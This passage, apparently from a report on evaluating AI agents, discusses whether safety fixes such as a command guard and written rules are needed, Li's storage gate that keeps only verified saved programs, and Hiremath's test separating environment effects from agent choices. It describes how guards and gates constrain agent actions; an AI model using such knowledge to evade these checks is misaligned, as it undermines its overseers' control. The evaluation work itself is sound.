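The rows with no failures don't show that the fixes are unnecessary. Zero failures in three runs is compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. The guard on commands never had anything to block, and the written ban on dashes remained in both copies. Only the test of the rule about reversed decisions put the agent in the relevant situation with the rule removed. The agent checked the newest entry first in all six runs, so there is no sign that it still needed the rule.

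An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did attempt the time-estimate task. It overestimated by at least a factor of two in two of three runs each with and without the written rule. These tests are too small to settle anything, but the 30 main runs took 10 minutes and cost about $3.55, so repeating them 20 times would still be cheap.

### Isolating one carrier

When several things carry over from run 1, the tester can switch one off and keep the rest. Li (2026) did this for saved programs in *PreAct*. Li's agent operates phones, computers and websites through their screens. When the agent completes a task, the system turns its actions into a program that can repeat the task later without calling a language model at each step.

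Some of these programs run to the end without doing the job. One went through every step of adding a contact and pressed "Save", but no contact appeared. Li therefore added a storage gate, which reruns each new program from a clean start and keeps it only if an independent evaluator confirms the result. This gate controls which programs the system may save, whereas the gates discussed so far block an agent's actions.

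Li ran the same tasks twice, first with an empty library and then with the programs saved from the first round. The table shows how the average number of solved tasks changed between rounds.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Change with storage gate | Change without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 6 | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| WebArena (website) | 12 | −4.0 | −5.75 |

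The storage gate improved the change between rounds by 2.6, 2.6 and 1.75 tasks. The result favoured the gate in 13 of 14 paired comparisons, and the other was a tie. The task sets are small, but the direction is consistent, so what the system saved probably affected the next round.

A simple before-and-after comparison on WebArena would have been misleading, because the agent did worse in the second round even with the storage gate. The gate had rejected about 83% of the programs, and the system had no other way to do those tasks. When Li let the full agent take over on those tasks, the drop shrank from 4.0 tasks to 1.0.

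A tester can check whether the environment carries effects from one run to the next by erasing the agent's memory and leaving everything else as the first run left it. Hiremath ran a test of this kind in a simulation of harmful content spreading through a network of 250 nodes. The environment recorded where harm had occurred and made it less likely to spread there again. Before the second run, Hiremath reset the agent's memory and the visible state and kept the policy frozen, so only the environment's record carried over. Hiremath calls the second run a "replay", but it is a live run.

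The outcome was the content's peak reach in the second run divided by its peak in the first. This ratio was 0.33 when the environment acted on its record. In a control, the policy could read the same record but the environment did not act on it, and the ratio was 0.98. When Hiremath switched off the environment's response for the second run only, the ratio rose to 0.91. Most of the reduction therefore came from the environment's response, and little from a change in the agent's choices.

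Hiremath's agents were small policies trained by reinforcement learning, so these numbers don't predict how a language model would behave. But the company could use the same design if Monday's block led its database to restrict the agent's account. The company would erase the agent's notes, keep the restriction and run Tuesday's task, then repeat the task with the restriction lifted. If harm differs while the agent's first attempts stay the same, the restriction changed the outcome.
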